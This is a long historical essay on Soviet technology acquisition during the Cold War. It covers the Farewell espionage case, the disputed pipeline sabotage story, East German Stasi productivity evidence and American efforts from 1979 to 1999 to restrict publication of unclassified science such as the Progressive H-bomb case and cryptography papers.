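In late 1973 the Nixon administration put Weiss in charge of a study of which computers it could prudently sell to communist countries. He compared the likely earnings with the risk to security. The Soviets had little foreign exchange, so American companies could expect to sell few machines. The Soviets would probably buy the most powerful ones, which were also useful for nuclear weapons calculations and code-breaking.

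Nixon adopted the study's recommendations on 14 March 1974 in National Security Decision Memorandum 247. The memorandum prohibited exports of the largest computers and restricted sales of the technology for making them. It also moderately raised the limit on the power of computers that could be exported under the rules of COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies agreed their embargo lists. The popular version leaves out this loosening. William Safire, a columnist who had worked down the hall from Weiss, wrote only of restrictions on computers and software in the Taipei Times (2004).

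Weiss himself estimated that the rules prevented little trade. Their effect on Soviet computing is harder to judge. He credited them with stopping Western help toward a Soviet supercomputer, and cited Roald Sagdeev, a science adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, who wrote in 1994 that Soviet computing and microelectronics had trailed the West by 15 years. But Soviet industry was already more than a decade behind before the rules existed. Weiss also recognised that the Soviets would now have to build their own large computers with help from espionage, and the requirement for IBM 370 documents fits that prediction.

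At the time, Weiss could not interest American intelligence in technology theft. The agencies had no requirement to collect information on it and few, if any, sources. When he and a few colleagues described what they had seen of the delegations, officials replied that there was no evidence of a grand design.

### Vetrov

Vetrov supplied the evidence in 1981. He was an engineer and KGB officer who had worked in Paris from 1965 to 1970, buying or stealing technology. *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024) traces the case to a drunken car crash in 1970. Jacques Prévost, a French electronics executive with ties to the DST, France's domestic counterintelligence service, helped Vetrov hide the accident from his superiors. Vetrov then went home to a job evaluating what Line X sent back, which let him see the whole program.

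In 1980 Vetrov, bitter about Soviet life and perhaps about his stalled career, contacted Prévost and offered to spy. He did not ask for money. He chose the DST because he believed the KGB had penetrated France's foreign intelligence service. The DST had little experience of working in Moscow, so it used a French businessman there and then a military attaché and his wife. Vetrov passed documents to the wife by swapping shopping baskets with her in a market.

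President François Mitterrand told Ronald Reagan about the source at the Ottawa summit in July 1981, and the documents reached the CIA in August. They named more than 200 Line X officers at ten KGB stations and contained more than 100 leads on agents those officers had recruited. They also listed what Line X had been asked to get, what it had obtained and what it still wanted.

Vetrov's reporting stopped in February 1982, after he killed a KGB officer in Moscow and tried to kill the woman he was having an affair with. A court sentenced him to twelve years for the attack. According to Oleson, a careless letter to his wife then led the KGB to discover his spying, and the authorities executed him in January 1983.

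According to Weiss, the documents showed that Line X had met two-thirds to three-fourths of its requirements. The white paper puts the rate much lower, at about one-third of VPK requirements "totally or partially" met each year. The figures may measure different things, since Weiss counted one KGB organisation's tasks and the white paper covers every collector. Weiss also gave no period, while the white paper's rate is annual. Unmet requirements stayed on the list, so if collectors met a third of the outstanding requirements each year, they would have met about 70 percent of any one year's list after three years. That would reconcile the figures, but neither source explains its method well enough to confirm it. The annual rate is safer to quote because the white paper at least defines it.

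### Expulsions

Western governments used the names Vetrov supplied to break up the network. France expelled 47 Soviet officials in 1983, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense counted 141 expulsions from 25 countries that year, including many people in trade posts. The leads also exposed agents such as Pierre Bourdiol, a French engineer who had passed on information about the Ariane rocket, and Manfred Rotsch, head of planning at a West German aircraft company.

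Totals for the whole operation vary. Weiss wrote that Western services expelled or compromised about 200 officers and sources. Oleson reports about 150 Line X officers expelled outside France and another 200 whom the KGB hurriedly withdrew. Together that is 350, more than Directorate T had abroad, so either some belonged to other branches or the count is too high.

Weiss called the expulsions a mortal blow from which Soviet technology collection "would not recover". They clearly hurt the KGB in Europe. The GRU lost less, by Weiss's own account, and the East European services and private traders could keep working. The white paper predicted that the VPK would fully satisfy more than 5,000 requirements between 1981 and 1985, up from about 3,500 in the previous five years. But if that forecast rested mainly on Vetrov's documents, it is weak evidence of what happened after the expulsions.

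### Altered products

The documents included lists of what Line X had not yet found. In January 1982 Weiss proposed to William Casey, the director of the CIA, that the United States supply some of these items, altered so that they would look genuine on arrival and fail later. Weiss argued that the plan would work even if the KGB discovered it, because the Soviets would then distrust everything else Line X had collected.

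Casey took the plan to Reagan, who approved it. The CIA, the Pentagon and the FBI then prepared the products with help from American companies. Weiss listed computer chips that ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines that the Soviets installed on a gas pipeline, and defective plans that disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon added misleading information on stealth and space defence. Oleson also repeats a story from the historian Derek Leebaert that the president of Texas Instruments let the Soviets intercept a chip tester in Rotterdam. American specialists had modified it to work well for a few months.

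Nobody has published a Soviet factory report or an American damage assessment that would show how much harm the products did. The Soviet space shuttle, one item on Weiss's list, shows why the harm is hard to judge. Weiss wrote that the shuttle was a design NASA had rejected, citing a conversation with NASA's administrator. According to the white paper, however, NASA documents saved Soviet shuttle designers years of research. The shuttle completed an uncrewed orbital flight in 1988, so the design was of some use even if NASA had rejected it.

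Weiss also claimed that the Soviets never detected the operation, though *Aviation Week* had published details of it in 1986. Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary who served with Weiss on the National Security Council, wrote that the Soviets eventually realised they had been stealing bogus technology.

### The Siberian pipeline explosion

Reed is also the source of the best-known story about the operation. In his 2004 memoir *At the Abyss*, he wrote that the KGB tried to steal control software for a gas pipeline from a Canadian supplier, and that the CIA had the software altered first. By his account, the program ran normally for a while, then reset pumps and valves to produce pressures that the pipe's welds could not withstand. Reed called the result "the most monumental non-nuclear explosion and fire ever seen from space".

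The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'*, a reprinted Washington Post report, adds that Reed dated the explosion to the summer of 1982 and that the CIA cleared him to publish the details. In his account, American commanders feared a missile launch or a small nuclear test until Weiss told his colleagues not to worry.

Weiss himself had not published this story. His 1996 article in a CIA journal mentions flawed turbines on a pipeline but no software or explosion. He may have had to leave the story out to protect secrets. He died in November 2003, a few months before Reed's book came out, so he could not confirm or correct it.

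Vasily Pchelintsev, who had headed the KGB office in the Tyumen region, where the explosion would most likely have occurred, called the story "rubbish". He told The Moscow Times (*KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*) that a pipeline did explode near Tobolsk, but in April 1982 and because of bad construction. Workers had left out both the weights meant to hold the pipe down in the marsh and a bend that would have let it expand. The pipe rose and stretched on a warm day, then contracted in the cold at night and snapped. The fire spread to a parallel line 12 metres away. No one was hurt, and the city of Chelyabinsk went without gas for a day during repairs. Pchelintsev said the lines served that city and were not part of the export pipeline to Western Europe.

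A former KGB officer had reasons to deny an American success, but his account is detailed, and the dates are hard to reconcile with Reed's story. Weiss proposed the scheme only in January 1982, and Reed said the software ran for four or five months before it failed. On that schedule, an explosion in April was impossible. For one in the summer, the CIA would have had to win approval, alter the program and get it into Soviet hands within weeks, and Soviet engineers would have had to install it almost at once.

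Reed's story also lacks independent support. Unredacted's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013), from a research group that specialises in obtaining secret US records, retold the story but acknowledged that the group had found no primary source or government document behind it. Reed said that the White House deliberations on how to use Vetrov's material left no written memoranda. The scholar Thomas Rid, whom Oleson quotes in a footnote, found no press reports from 1982 confirming the explosion, although the press did report other Soviet pipeline accidents in those years. A review of Rid's book in Inside Story adds that declassified Soviet accounts of computer sabotage do not mention the explosion, and that experts thought such code would have been almost impossible to hide in the simple software of the time.

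Retellings have nevertheless increased the reported damage. Oleson's main text puts the loss of hard currency in the billions of dollars, while his footnotes record the doubts. In *Story of Gus Weiss* (2020), a short note, the security specialist Bruce Schneier questions whether the sabotage caused an explosion and whether there was one at all. Pchelintsev's testimony makes it likely that an explosion of some kind happened in 1982. Reed is the only source for the claim that the CIA caused it, and his timetable makes that improbable.

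## What the Soviet Union took openly, and how much it helped

Most of the documents that reached Moscow through the VPK's program were unclassified. The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that Soviet bloc collectors gathered about 100,000 documents a year around 1980, about 90 percent of them unclassified. However, the acquisitions that Soviet officials valued most were mainly things that Western governments had tried to restrict. The large share of unclassified documents looks like a reason to publish less, but the higher value Soviet officials placed on restricted items looks like a reason to leave publishing alone and guard factories better.

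### Volume and value

If 90 percent of 100,000 documents a year were unclassified, about 10,000 were classified. Between 10 and 20 percent of the unclassified documents, or 9,000 to 18,000, were still under some control because a company treated them as proprietary or export rules covered them. That leaves 72,000 to 81,000 documents a year that anyone could lawfully have obtained.

In their military research, Soviet engineers used only about 20,000 of the 100,000 documents, but about half of the 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware that arrived each year. The white paper does not identify the documents they used. Even if they used every classified document, at least 10,000 of those they used must have been unclassified. But nearly all of these could have been controlled documents, since classified and controlled documents together numbered between 19,000 and 28,000. The totals therefore do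 not show whether fully open documents contributed a great deal or almost nothing.

Soviet collectors fully met more than 3,500 requirements between 1976 and 1980, and Soviet officials rated about 5 to 10 percent of these, or 175 to 350, as the most significant for military research. About 76 percent of the documents and hardware in this top group were probably classified, embargoed or under some other Western control, which leaves roughly a quarter that were uncontrolled.

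The Academy of Sciences and the two state committees, which collected mainly by overt means, together met about 20 percent of the fulfilled requirements, or some 700 in five years. They supplied only about 5 percent of the most significant acquisitions, which would mean 9 to 18 requirements. The intelligence services and their East European partners were involved in about 90 percent of that top group.

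The 5 percent figure understates the value of open sources, because intelligence officers collected open material too. If 24 percent of the top acquisitions were uncontrolled, and only 10 percent arrived without help from an intelligence service, then intelligence officers brought in uncontrolled items that made up at least 14 percent of the total. This estimate is rough because the two percentages may not cover exactly the same items. A later expert panel reviewed secret evidence for the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* (1987) and asked the intelligence agencies to distinguish better between espionage, illegal diversion and open acquisition. It reported that senior Western intelligence officials ranked espionage as the most valuable channel for the Soviet military, followed by diversion and then uncontrolled technology.

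The volume of open material collected did not match its value, partly because collecting it took so little effort or risk. A collector could safely bring home a full set of conference papers whether or not anyone had asked for them, and most of what arrived went unused. Stealing a radar manual could send an agent to prison, so collectors had reason to try only when a designer wanted it badly.

The VPK's procedure also made open sources look less useful than they were, because designers requested only what the literature left out. An engineer who found his answer in a VINITI abstract had no reason to ask the KGB for it, and his success would not have appeared in the VPK's statistics. The ratings are therefore a poor guide to how much Soviet engineers learned from open literature, since they mainly measure what the engineers still needed after reading it.

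The Soviets most needed help with engineering and production, and companies usually keep their production methods to themselves.

### NASA reports and public databases

From the mid-1970s to the early 1980s, NASA was the Soviet Union's most important source of unclassified aerospace documents. NASA documents and NASA-funded contractor studies covered nearly every aspect of the space shuttle, including its airframe, materials, flight computers and engines. Some included computer programs for analysing the design. According to the white paper, these documents saved Soviet shuttle designers years of work.

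The designers did not get everything from the open reports, since the KGB also collected documents on the shuttle's heat shielding. The designers may well have learned from the open reports which papers to ask for.

A second source was the National Technical Information Service, the part of the Commerce Department that distributes unclassified government reports to the public. Soviet collectors went to it for Pentagon and contractor documents on the design, evaluation and testing of American weapons. Its database included reports on the Sidewinder air-to-air missile, the Redeye shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, the F-15 fighter and the B-52 bomber.

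Electronic databases made such reports easier to find, and the white paper predicted that the Soviets would seek wider online access from Moscow. It also warned that individually harmless abstracts might together reveal something sensitive about American strategic forces. The idea is reasonable, but the white paper gave no example, and it did not estimate how much the databases had saved the Soviets. Its case for screening the databases rested on the titles available and on Soviet interest in them.

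### Conferences and universities

The evidence on conferences is better, because Soviet officials evaluated what they got from particular meetings. The VPK's program identified at least 35 conferences worldwide as potential sources, and often named them in advance. Their subjects ranged from lasers and missile engines to marine technology.

The International Radar Conference came first in the Soviet ranking. GRU officers brought back circuit designs that helped improve satellite radars and radars that detect aircraft beyond the horizon. The KGB covered the second-ranked meeting, on integrated optics, which helped Soviet engineers design a new kind of device for fibre-optic communications. A conference of an IEEE society ranked third and helped improve a radar that detects low-flying targets. Four other conferences contributed to work on jamming, space-based nuclear reactors, proximity fuzes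 (which explode a shell near its target) and coatings for solar cells on spacecraft.

The Soviets estimated that information from these conferences saved them millions of rubles in long-range military research, or roughly 100 man-years of effort. The Office of the Secretary of Defense gave that figure for the seven meetings it described, so it may not cover all 35. Averaged over the seven, the saving was about 14 man-years per conference, an excellent return on registration fees and airfare, but the same officials attributed much larger savings to stolen weapons documents.

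Soviet collectors targeted about 20 American universities in the late 1970s and more than 60 by the early 1980s. Most of the information they sought for the VPK was applied technology and engineering. They looked to Carnegie-Mellon, Kentucky, Michigan and others for work on strong, heat-resistant alloys and methods of making parts from metal powder. They sought hydraulic control systems suited to aircraft and the Soviet shuttle from Kansas and Ohio State, and research relevant to beam weapons from Denver and Princeton. The State Committee for Science and Technology had separate requirements for basic research for military and civilian use.

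About 2,000 Soviet bloc citizens a year entered the United States for reasons other than tourism, and some of them probably collected for the VPK. Universities that could meet more Soviet military research needs tended to host more bloc scientists with matching backgrounds. But a metallurgist with no intelligence duties would also want to visit a strong metallurgy department. The white paper acknowledged that little data showed specific visitors had orders to collect for military projects.

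The three overt collecting bodies obtained similarly practical material: information on composite materials for missiles, acoustic data for submarine sonars, and designs for machines that check the dimensions of weapon parts.

### Patents, trade shows and legal sales

Patents and trade shows are harder to assess because the white paper gives no figures or cases for either. The omission is only weak evidence that Soviet engineers neglected them. A ministry could order copies of American patents without a KGB officer's help, so the VPK's records would be a poor source on such orders.

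Legal purchases sometimes mattered more than documents. The National Academies panel singled out "keystone equipment", meaning machines that, even in small numbers, make it possible to produce large quantities of other equipment. Its example was precision grinders for ball bearings, which the Soviet Union had bought legally. Governments could have restricted such sales without restricting access to any research paper.

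### Three copied technologies

The most impressive single benefit in the Soviet records came from documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter. When a fighter's radar points down at a low-flying aircraft, it also receives a strong echo from the ground. The radar can separate the two echoes because the aircraft's motion over the ground shifts the frequency of its echo by a different amount. Soviet engineers used the F-18 documents as the technical basis for new radars that could separate the echoes and guide weapons to the target. They credited American component designs, terrain-mapping functions, and algorithms for the fast Fourier transform, a quick way to separate a signal into its frequencies.

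The basic Fourier method had been in the open literature since 1965. The documents showed how to build it into a working fighter radar, a kind of detail that published mathematics leaves out. Soviet officials estimated that the documents saved about five years of development, as well as project costs that the Office of the Secretary of Defense valued at $55 million. Documents on the F-18 and F-14 also prompted two long-term projects to design a new air-to-air missile and helped engineers specify equipment to counter both aircraft's radars.

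The KGB and GRU obtained the radar documents, and the National Academies panel counted radar of this type among the losses to espionage, so this was not a success for open collection. According to the white paper, William Bell, the Hughes radar specialist who worked for Polish intelligence, also advanced Soviet technology by about five years and saved tens of millions of rubles. Some of that saving may be counted twice. The panel argued that such thefts could not justify tighter export controls, since export controls do not stop spies. For the same reason, the thefts do not justify restricting journals.

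Microchips were easier to get. The Soviet KR580IK80A microprocessor was a modified version of Intel's 8080A, and its name kept most of the American part number. Soviet manufacturers also directly copied a family of standard chips from Texas Instruments, which had gone into Soviet weapons since the mid-1970s. A Western engineer with samples of the Soviet and American chips could compare them, so this evidence does not depend on a Soviet manager's estimate of his own savings.

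For the Ryad computers, Soviet engineers copied IBM's architecture, meaning the set of instructions a computer obeys and the way its main parts work together. A factory can build the same architecture from different components, and a compatible machine can run programs written for the original. Soviet designers therefore gained a proven design and access to a large body of existing software, but they also made their next machine depend on IBM's decisions.

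### Counting the rubles

According to VPK figures, the total saving in research costs between 1976 and 1980 was 1.4 billion rubles. The tank and electro-optics, aviation, communications and electronics industries reported the largest savings. In the late 1970s the VPK was reserving about half a billion rubles a year for acquisitions, which would come to 2.5 billion over five years, more than the reported saving.

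That comparison makes the program look worse than it was. The VPK probably spent much less than it reserved, because about two-thirds of requirements went unmet each year. The savings figure probably left out capital costs, and no sum in rubles captures the military value of having a better radar sooner. Still, the 1.4 billion does not show that savings on research covered the program's cost.

The man-year estimates are less reliable and indicate orders of magnitude at most. The aviation ministry and the ministry for tanks and electro-optics together saved research worth about $800 million, which the Office of the Secretary of Defense converted to more than 100,000 man-years. At that rate, the $55 million saved from the F-18 documents would be almost 7,000 man-years. The white paper gives "over a thousand", but that figure covers only the manpower portion.

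The claim that Western technology helped virtually every Soviet military research project, more than 5,000 a year in the early 1980s, covers very different degrees of help. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the technology led engineers to change their approach in about a hundred projects a year and to start several hundred new ones. It eliminated or shortened stages of more than a thousand others. In by far the largest group, several thousand projects, it only raised "technical levels", a term that could mean anything from a new guidance system to a better grade of steel.

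Soviet officials and the Pentagon both had reasons to make the benefits look large. The Pentagon was campaigning for tighter controls and could use almost any of these figures in support. The high share of unclassified documents supported its proposal to screen public databases, and the high share of controlled items among the best acquisitions supported stricter export licensing.

The National Academies panel also suspected that Soviet officials had inflated their success. It was unconvinced by a separate Pentagon study of how much the Soviets had saved and how much countering their new weapons would cost the West. Even with access to intelligence, the panel found that it was rarely possible to say with relative certainty that Western dual-use technology had contributed substantially to a Soviet military development.

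### The East German records

East Germany offers a better test, because researchers can use its files to compare what spies delivered with what factories later produced. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimates the effect of two decades of spying on the productivity gap between the two Germanies. Their 2017 working paper of the same title describes the data and method in detail, though some of its estimates differ from the published ones.

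The data come from an electronic catalogue kept by the Stasi, the East German security ministry, which survived the fall of the regime largely by luck. It lists 189,725 scientific and technical items from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989. Stasi evaluators recorded each item's date, source and subject keywords. The economists used the keywords to match 151,627 items to sixteen industries. About two-thirds of the matched items concerned computers, electronics and office equipment.

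They then calculated each industry's total factor productivity, the part of its output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. In simplified form, their equation is

Δ ln(W/E) = ρ(S/Y) + ηP − θ ln(W/E) + industry effects + year effects + error

W and E are West and East German productivity in an industry, so the left side is the change in the gap over the next three years. S is the number of items that arrived in the previous three years, and Y is the industry's East German output. P is the difference between West and East in patent applications relative to output, used as a proxy for ordinary research. The remaining terms account for the size of the existing gap, lasting differences between industries, and events that affected all industries in a given year.

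The main estimate of ρ in the 2017 draft was −0.049, so the gap narrowed more where more information had arrived. An industry with an inflow one standard deviation larger than another's (1.4 more items per million euros of output) closed the gap by about 7 percentage points more over three years.

Such a correlation could mislead, because the Stasi might have sent spies into industries that its government expected to improve anyway, or to fall behind. Glitz and Meyersson tried to correct for this in two ways. First, they used only the flow of information predicted by informants already active in 1970, whom the Stasi had placed before it could know what later years would bring. Second, they used the sudden loss of productive informants, reasoning that people usually retire or change jobs for reasons unrelated to East German industrial plans.

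Both methods gave larger effects (−0.066 and −0.121) than the main estimate, but the differences were not statistically significant. The second method could overstate the benefit if West German counterintelligence had worked hardest in the industries that were advancing fastest, but the economists found no sign that it had. They also checked whether the Stasi's information predicted the gap between West Germany and eighteen other developed economies, which had received none of it, and found no effect for those countries taken together.

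In the published version, Glitz and Meyersson concluded that without the spying, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) describes the same result as a gain of about 15 percent over what productivity would have been, worth roughly 10 billion euros a year. The comparable loss in the 2017 draft was only about 6 percent, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The effect was also modest compared with the gap between the two economies, since by the draft's figures West German productivity was still almost three times East German productivity in 1989.

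Only a small part of the material seems to have mattered. Stasi evaluators rated 2.8 percent of the items they graded "very valuable", and these had by far the largest estimated effect. The two middle grades, which covered about 90 percent of graded items, had no detectable effect. Low-grade items also seemed to help, so the evaluators' judgement was imperfect. The pattern still resembles the Soviet one, in which officials rated no more than a tenth of the fulfilled requirements as most significant.

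The benefit also depended on what East German industry could already do. It was largest in the quarter of industries closest to the West German level and too small to detect in the quarter furthest behind. Cohen and Levinthal's idea of absorptive capacity would predict this pattern.

The study measures informants' deliveries, not the reading of journals, so it cannot show how much open literature helped. Some of those deliveries may have been open literature, however. The most prolific source, code-named "Froebel", worked at the East German embassy in Washington and sent 5,344 items in about seven years, many of which could have come from bookshops and government reports. The result may also overstate the benefit to the Soviet Union, whose engineers, unlike East Germany's, could not read stolen West German documents in their own language.

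### Effects on domestic research

Industries that received more of the Stasi's information later applied for fewer patents. In the 2017 draft, the same increase of 1.4 items per million euros of output went with about 0.16 fewer patent applications, roughly half the average of 0.31. The statistical evidence for this drop is weaker than for the effect on productivity. The historian Kristie Macrakis had already argued from Stasi files that money spent on stealing technology came at the expense of East Germany's own research.

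Patents may be a poor measure of that research. *Innovation Under Central Planning* (Frieling, 2021), a student thesis, found no significant relationship between East German patenting and later productivity growth in sixteen industries from 1950 to 1989. Frieling thought the country's unusual patent system had probably raised the number of applications. If many were for inventions of little use, losing some would have done the economy little harm.

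Hünermund and Hipp (2024), in *Inventor Mobility After the Fall of the Berlin Wall*, followed more than 25,000 East Germans who had been patenting just before reunification. After reunification, those in fields with more access to stolen Western knowledge were more likely to move to a new employer and keep inventing. Working with copied technology seems to have given them skills that a market economy could use, even if it had reduced how many new inventions their old employers produced.

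### Why copying did not close the computer gap

The sources disagree about how far behind the Soviets were. The Office of the Secretary of Defense claimed in 1985 that Western equipment had helped cut the overall lag in microelectronics from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to 4 to 6 years. Two years later, the National Academies panel put the average lag in most dual-use technology at 5 to 10 years and saw no sign that it was shrinking. Weiss cited Sagdeev's estimate of 15 years for computing and microelectronics.

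The figures cover different things, and an industry can make a few modern chips in one plant long before it can make reliable computers in large numbers. The Pentagon also had a reason to report a shrinking gap, because that made the leak of technology seem urgent. But even the Pentagon estimated that the Soviets were still years behind after acquiring thousands of pieces of chip-making equipment.

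Copying involves a delay because the original has to exist before anyone can request it, and then collectors have to get it, engineers have to understand it and a factory has to learn to make it. If the leader brings out a new generation every three years and the copier needs six years to put one into production, the copier will always be two generations behind, however faithfully he copies. He can catch up only by copying faster or by designing something of his own.

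Just obtaining the material could take a long time. In November 1986 the head of Carl Zeiss Jena, the East German optics and electronics company, applied to the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. The deliveries that Macrakis dated, which Glitz and Meyersson quote, came 18 to 21 months later. In an article excerpted by OODA Loop, Macrakis said that industrial espionage had "hit a wall" over this chip, after earlier successes such as reverse-engineering the IBM 360.

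The later steps became harder as chips became more complex. To copy a new one, engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, work out how they fitted together, and master each stage of manufacturing. The white paper predicted that this would widen the Soviet lag in microelectronics, despite its claim that the lag had recently shrunk. The National Academies panel observed that American companies took a long time to reproduce their own products in foreign subsidiaries, even with full access to the equipment and every detail of the process. It concluded that losing a few units of most products was unlikely to matter much militarily.

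The panel thought that relying on generally outdated Western equipment might have maintained or even widened the Soviet lag, particularly in computing. The drop in East German patents suggests one way this could happen, since engineers who spend their careers reproducing foreign designs may get less practice in making their own. The need for compatibility could also have contributed, because once the Soviets had built their large computers and software around IBM's architecture, choosing a different design would have meant giving up much of that work.

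Soviet computing had other problems, though. Managers who tried a new process risked missing their production quotas, and secrecy kept laboratories from learning from one another. These problems would have held the industry back even without copying, and they also made copying more attractive. No one can know how Soviet computing would have developed without spying, but the East German estimates give some idea. In computers and electronics, which received most of the Stasi's information, West German productivity went from 376 percent above the East German level in 1972 to 416 percent above it in 1989. In the 2017 draft's simulation, the gap would have reached 562 percent without spying, even if East Germany had done more research of its own. Copying probably kept East Germany from falling further behind, but it did not close the gap. In the article excerpted by OODA Loop, Meyersson called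 espionage "a way to keep up" and said it was not a strategy for becoming a world leader.

Keeping up may be enough for a military. The National Academies panel found that much of the equipment in Soviet units was as modern as its Western counterpart, although the West generally led in the most advanced weapons. Soviet defence projects had first claim on the country's best people and components. Western weapons also often used older technology than was sold commercially, so a Soviet designer who copied a chip several years old might still match the chip in the American aircraft he was trying to counter.

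## American attempts to restrict unclassified science, 1979 to 1999

The American government can classify research it carries out or pays for. Keeping unclassified work from Soviet readers was harder, because professors, magazines and companies controlled that work and the First Amendment protects their right to publish it. Between 1979 and 1999, officials still tried to restrict a magazine article, mathematics papers, conference talks, computer databases, library use and a graduate student's code. They relied on laws about nuclear data, patents and arms exports, on conditions in research grants, and sometimes only on persuasion, but most of the restrictions did not last.

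### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, sent the Department of Energy an article on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked it to check the technical details. Howard Morland, the freelancer who wrote the article, said he had taken everything from unclassified sources. The department replied that a significant portion was secret and offered to help rewrite the article. The editors refused, and the government sued.

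American courts strongly presume that an order stopping publication in advance, called a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of decisions about the Vietnam War. But this time the government had a specific statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The act covers all data on the design of atomic weapons, whoever produces it, so lawyers call such data "born secret". A private citizen can break the law by publishing it with reason to believe that publication will injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

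The government also argued that public facts could become secret when combined, and it claimed the power to censor any combination that threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm. The trial judge, Robert Warren, was largely persuaded. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), he found that some of the article's key concepts were not public, and that Morland had needed real skill to pick out the relevant facts and fit them together. The physicist Hans Bethe had sworn that the public literature did not reveal the design.

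Warren doubted that anyone could use the article to build a bomb in a basement, since a bomb takes a large industry and many good scientists. He worried about a medium-sized country that had both and could use the article to avoid fruitless lines of research. To show how long a simple oversight can last, he cited French physicists of the late 1930s whose equation did not fully account for neutrons from one fission causing others. No nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

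He then reasoned that a later court could correct the damage to press freedom if he wrongly stopped the magazine, but nobody could undo a nuclear war if wrongly letting it publish contributed to one. On 26 March he issued a preliminary injunction, which as far as he knew was the first of its kind in American history.

The injunction held for about six months. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then explained the design in a letter to another senator, which a newspaper also printed. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, the government then dropped the case, an appeals court vacated the injunction, and the article came out in November.

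The government's case against publishing Morland's article was about as strong as it could expect, since it had a statute written for the purpose and the article concerned the most destructive weapon in existence. It still lost control of the information, because other people could piece it together from public facts as Morland had. The lawsuit probably encouraged them, and it showed every foreign weapons laboratory that his article was worth reading. Even the weapons experts disagreed about the danger. Morland's introduction to *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence* describes how Ray Kidder, a weapon designer at the Livermore laboratory, became the star witness for publication. Because the government dropped the case, no higher court ruled on whether it may censor a combination of public facts.

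### Cryptography papers

Morland had pieced together a secret that the government already held, but academic cryptographers, who design and attack codes, were producing new results that it might not have. In 1977 the IEEE scheduled a symposium with several papers on powerful new encryption methods. Joseph Meyer, a member, warned the IEEE that the speakers might be breaking the arms export law, which treated some cryptography as a munition. Meyer gave only his home address, but he turned out to work for the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Professors presented some of their students' papers so that their universities would defend the speakers if necessary. The symposium went ahead, and the government did nothing. Bobby Inman, then the NSA's director, denied trying to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on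 his own.

The next attempt had legal force. In 1978 the Patent Office invoked a 1951 law on secret inventions against George Davida, an engineer at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, after his university applied for a patent on an encryption device he had invented. The office told him that he risked two years in prison if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone but federal agents. It gave no reason, end date or route of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler. Both orders drew protests and wide press coverage, and the office lifted them within months. This account comes from Wallerstein's history for the National Academies, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982).

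The NSA had good reason to worry that foreign governments could learn from open papers how to make codes it could not break, or discover that their existing codes were weak. They might also find weaknesses in American codes. A new theoretical result could shorten the useful life of code machines, which stay in service for decades. Some American equipment in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was working on machines meant to last until 2030. But Wallerstein noted that American businesses needed strong encryption against fraud and sabotage, so too much secrecy could also harm national security.

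In 1980 the NSA reviewed two grant proposals for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's academic research. The applicants were Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of the RSA cipher. The NSA concluded that publishing their probable results would seriously damage national security, and suggested that they talk to the NSA about support instead. The NSF funded Adleman anyway, on condition that he hold back any potentially classifiable result for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to the wording of this condition, and his grant came through more than nine months after Adleman's, once MIT and the NSF had agreed on a milder version.

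Meanwhile a nine-member group that included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel looked for a compromise. It rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearance and could not judge how much secrecy was needed. Under the voluntary system that began in 1981, authors sent papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA could ask for changes, and an author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee or publish anyway. Davida, a member of the group, wrote the only dissent. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and he feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one.

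By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It saw security implications in two, and settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. The scheme burdened researchers very little, but it is impossible to tell whether it kept anything valuable from the Soviets. The NSA most feared that a "blockbuster", a radical breakthrough, might slip through, and an author could avoid the scheme by not taking part. Other sciences could not easily copy the scheme. Cryptography had a few dozen researchers who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and one agency was competent to judge them all.

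### Inman's warning

In January 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, also asked scientists in other fields to voluntarily let the government see sensitive papers. He told a meeting in Washington that if they did not, a "tidal wave of public outrage" could bring tougher restrictions.

Inman (1982) made the case at more length the next month in a magazine article, *Classifying Science*, which proposed that peer reviewers consider possible harm to the nation both before the research began and before publication. He named computers, electronics, lasers, crop projections and manufacturing procedures as fields where publication could do damage. He argued that it made little difference whether a foreign power copied data from a journal in a library or received it from an agent. Professors already let companies restrict publication to protect trade secrets, and he did not see why a company's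 profits should count for more than national security.

Inman also answered critics who wanted the government to prove its case in public. He wrote that the reason a fact is dangerous is often more sensitive than the fact itself, so publishing the reason would do the damage the restriction was meant to prevent. He suggested that congressional committees could examine the decisions in secret instead. He also wanted quick appeals and compensation for researchers, and pointed out that the government does eventually release old secrets.

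William Carey, head of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, replied on the same pages. He thought officials who did not understand the research would search proposals for key words and order secrecy on that basis. Discoveries come from combining clues found by different scientists, often by luck, so nobody can say beforehand which papers matter. Carey blamed Soviet controls for the mediocrity of much Soviet science and saw no sense in adopting them. If cryptography needed the same secrecy as nuclear weapons, he wrote, the government should make that case to Congress.

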